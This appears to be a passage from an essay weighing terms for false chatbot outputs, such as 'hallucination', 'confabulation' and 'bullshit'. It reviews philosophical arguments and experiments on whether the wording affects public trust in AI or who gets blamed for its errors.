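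These standards may be too strict. We call people "rusty" though they don't rust, and "computer virus" has been a helpful term even though biologists argue about whether viruses are alive. Confabulation also includes false explanations of one's own choices, and the model that misdescribed how it did addition fits that fairly well. But the objection still has force against Sui and colleagues. They value confabulation because of what storytelling does for people, so the comparison between models and people has to hold for how they make sense of things.

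Some writers defend the word "bullshit". Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting*, worry about a chatbot making up medical facts while a patient waits in the next room, and think people need the right words to describe such problems before they become too big to fix. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the most detailed case, using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who try to hide the truth, and bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT produces convincing text without trying to describe the world, so it is bullshitting even when its text is true.

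Hicks and his co-authors separate hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which doesn't. They are confident only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit seems to need a speaker with an agenda. To argue that ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, Hicks and his co-authors rely partly on the fact that people can usefully describe it as if it had intentions, but this doesn't show that it has any.

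The bullshit theory also fits older models better than newer ones. Developers now train models to abstain when they are likely to be wrong. That training may not give a model any concern for the truth, but whether the model answers now depends partly on how likely it is to be right.

The word "bullshit" also compares chatbots to people. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that Gunkel and Coghlan made this point against the word's supporters, many of whom say they want to avoid such comparisons. Gunkel and Coghlan don't object to metaphors, and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" fit better than "bullshit".

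In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) want to avoid psychological language altogether. They object even to saying that AI makes mistakes or makes up facts. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who warned in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it does. Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do and specifying its inputs and outputs. They think this would also make it harder to forget the people who build and sell the systems.

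Others have proposed replacements. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) suggests "false output", with separate names for a model drifting from the truth, a user mistaking fluency for reliability, and the two reinforcing each other. The second category is awkward because a user may trust an output too much even when it is true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mills and Angell's proposal, "AI mirage", which attributes the illusion to the user instead of the machine. The term doesn't blame users, since anybody can see a mirage, but nobody makes a mirage, so it obscures the developer's role as much as "hallucination" does.

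Pantsar and Fabry ask what any metaphor adds to plain terms such as "inaccurate", "wrong" or "undesired". These terms are often good enough, but "wrong" doesn't cover the summary that correctly added "2016" to an article with no date, and "undesired" doesn't specify who has to desire the output. The shopkeeper who asked for a fake review wanted what the model wrote, but the people who read it online didn't.

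### Scientists who want to keep the outputs

Some scientists dislike "hallucination" for the opposite reason, that it makes good work sound bad. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that they avoid the word because it reminds people of LSD and because they see a model's inventions as conjectures that may turn out to be true. This is a sensible worry for a protein designer applying for a grant. Others have kept the word, and a 2021 protein design paper uses it in its title.

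Researchers who value some of the outputs often add a second term, as Yang and colleagues did with "intelligent" and "defective" hallucinations. A neutral word always needs this addition because it doesn't distinguish the useful outputs from the faulty ones. Courts likewise need the word "murder" as well as "killing".

If a confabulation is by definition worthless or harmful, then "useful confabulation" is a contradiction, and Sui and colleagues are wrong whatever their data show. Most of the technical definitions only require a statement to be false, and a false statement can be useful, as when HyDE uses an inaccurate passage to find accurate documents. Under these definitions, a critic would still have to show that a given confabulation does no good.

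The table applies several of these words to the unsupported sentence about Ann Tolley keeping her father's accounts and to the true date of her wedding, which was copied from the archives into a biography.

| Word and meaning | Her father's accounts, in a biography | The same sentence, in a story | Her true wedding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, in the usual AI sense | Yes | No | No |
| Confabulation, as an impulse to tell stories | Yes | Yes | No |
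| Confabulation, as the basis of all thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit, as text produced without regard for truth | Yes | Debatable | Yes |
| Fabrication, as made-up findings | Yes | No | No |
| Factually incorrect | Nobody knows | Doesn't apply | No |

Only "hallucination" and "fabrication" single out the one sentence of the three that would mislead a reader, because they include a judgement about how the text presents it. The broader senses are better suited to explaining how a model writes, but calling every sentence "bullshit", including the wedding date, doesn't help a biographer decide which ones to delete.

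Another difficulty with Sui and colleagues' sense of the word is that they define confabulation as an impulse but measure it in replies that other researchers had labelled as hallucinated. This makes it easy to go from saying that the impulse is valuable to saying that the false replies are. But the impulse might be valuable even in a model that never expressed it in a biography.

### Whether the label changes what readers think

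Nearly everyone in this debate assumes that the choice of word affects how much people trust a chatbot or whom they blame for its errors. No published experiment seems to have tested this by changing only the name of the error. The nearest evidence, from studies of human-like language in general, gives the assumption little support.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products. Some people saw descriptions with human-like language, and others saw versions without it. Overall, the human-like language made people no more likely to trust the products. The combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like language seemed to matter more. Bender and Inie both worked on this study, but they don't mention its result in their 2026 essay, where they state that such language promotes misplaced trust.

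In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of opinions. Their participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half saw neutral versions such as "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read alarming articles about the dangers of AI. The analysis covered 815 people, all in the United States.

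The researchers compared the groups with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI would match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect.

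After a single sitting, readers of the alarming articles saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, so the experiment could detect changes in those views. But even the alarming articles didn't change how much responsibility people assigned to users or developers. Views about blame may be hard to change in an hour with any text, so the study provides weaker evidence about blame than about the other opinions. Hou and colleagues also warn that a small effect could build up over years of reading.

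Stronger framing can affect how people see language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people watched a short video presenting language models as companions, machines or tools. Those who saw the companion video attributed more developed thoughts and emotions to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos changed attitudes such as trust, but not beliefs about the models' minds. But a video about companionship is a much stronger message than one noun in a news report.

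Researchers could easily test the effect of the noun by showing people the same wrong answer from a chatbot, with a note calling it a hallucination, a confabulation, a fabrication or an error. They could then ask who was to blame, and give people a second answer to see whether they checked it. The result might depend on how familiar the word is. Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023 because of its new AI meaning, and many people may now hear it as a plain term for a chatbot error, without thinking of its older meaning. "Confabulation" is much rarer, and some readers may not realise that it means anything is wrong.

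The programmer Simon Willison lost patience with the argument in 2023. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, he says that models "hallucinate or confabulate" and then explains both words as "they make things up!" His favourite example is a chatbot that invents the contents of a web page from its address. "Lie" is probably the least accurate word suggested, since it implies an intention to deceive, but Willison wanted a warning that people would understand before they relied on an answer.
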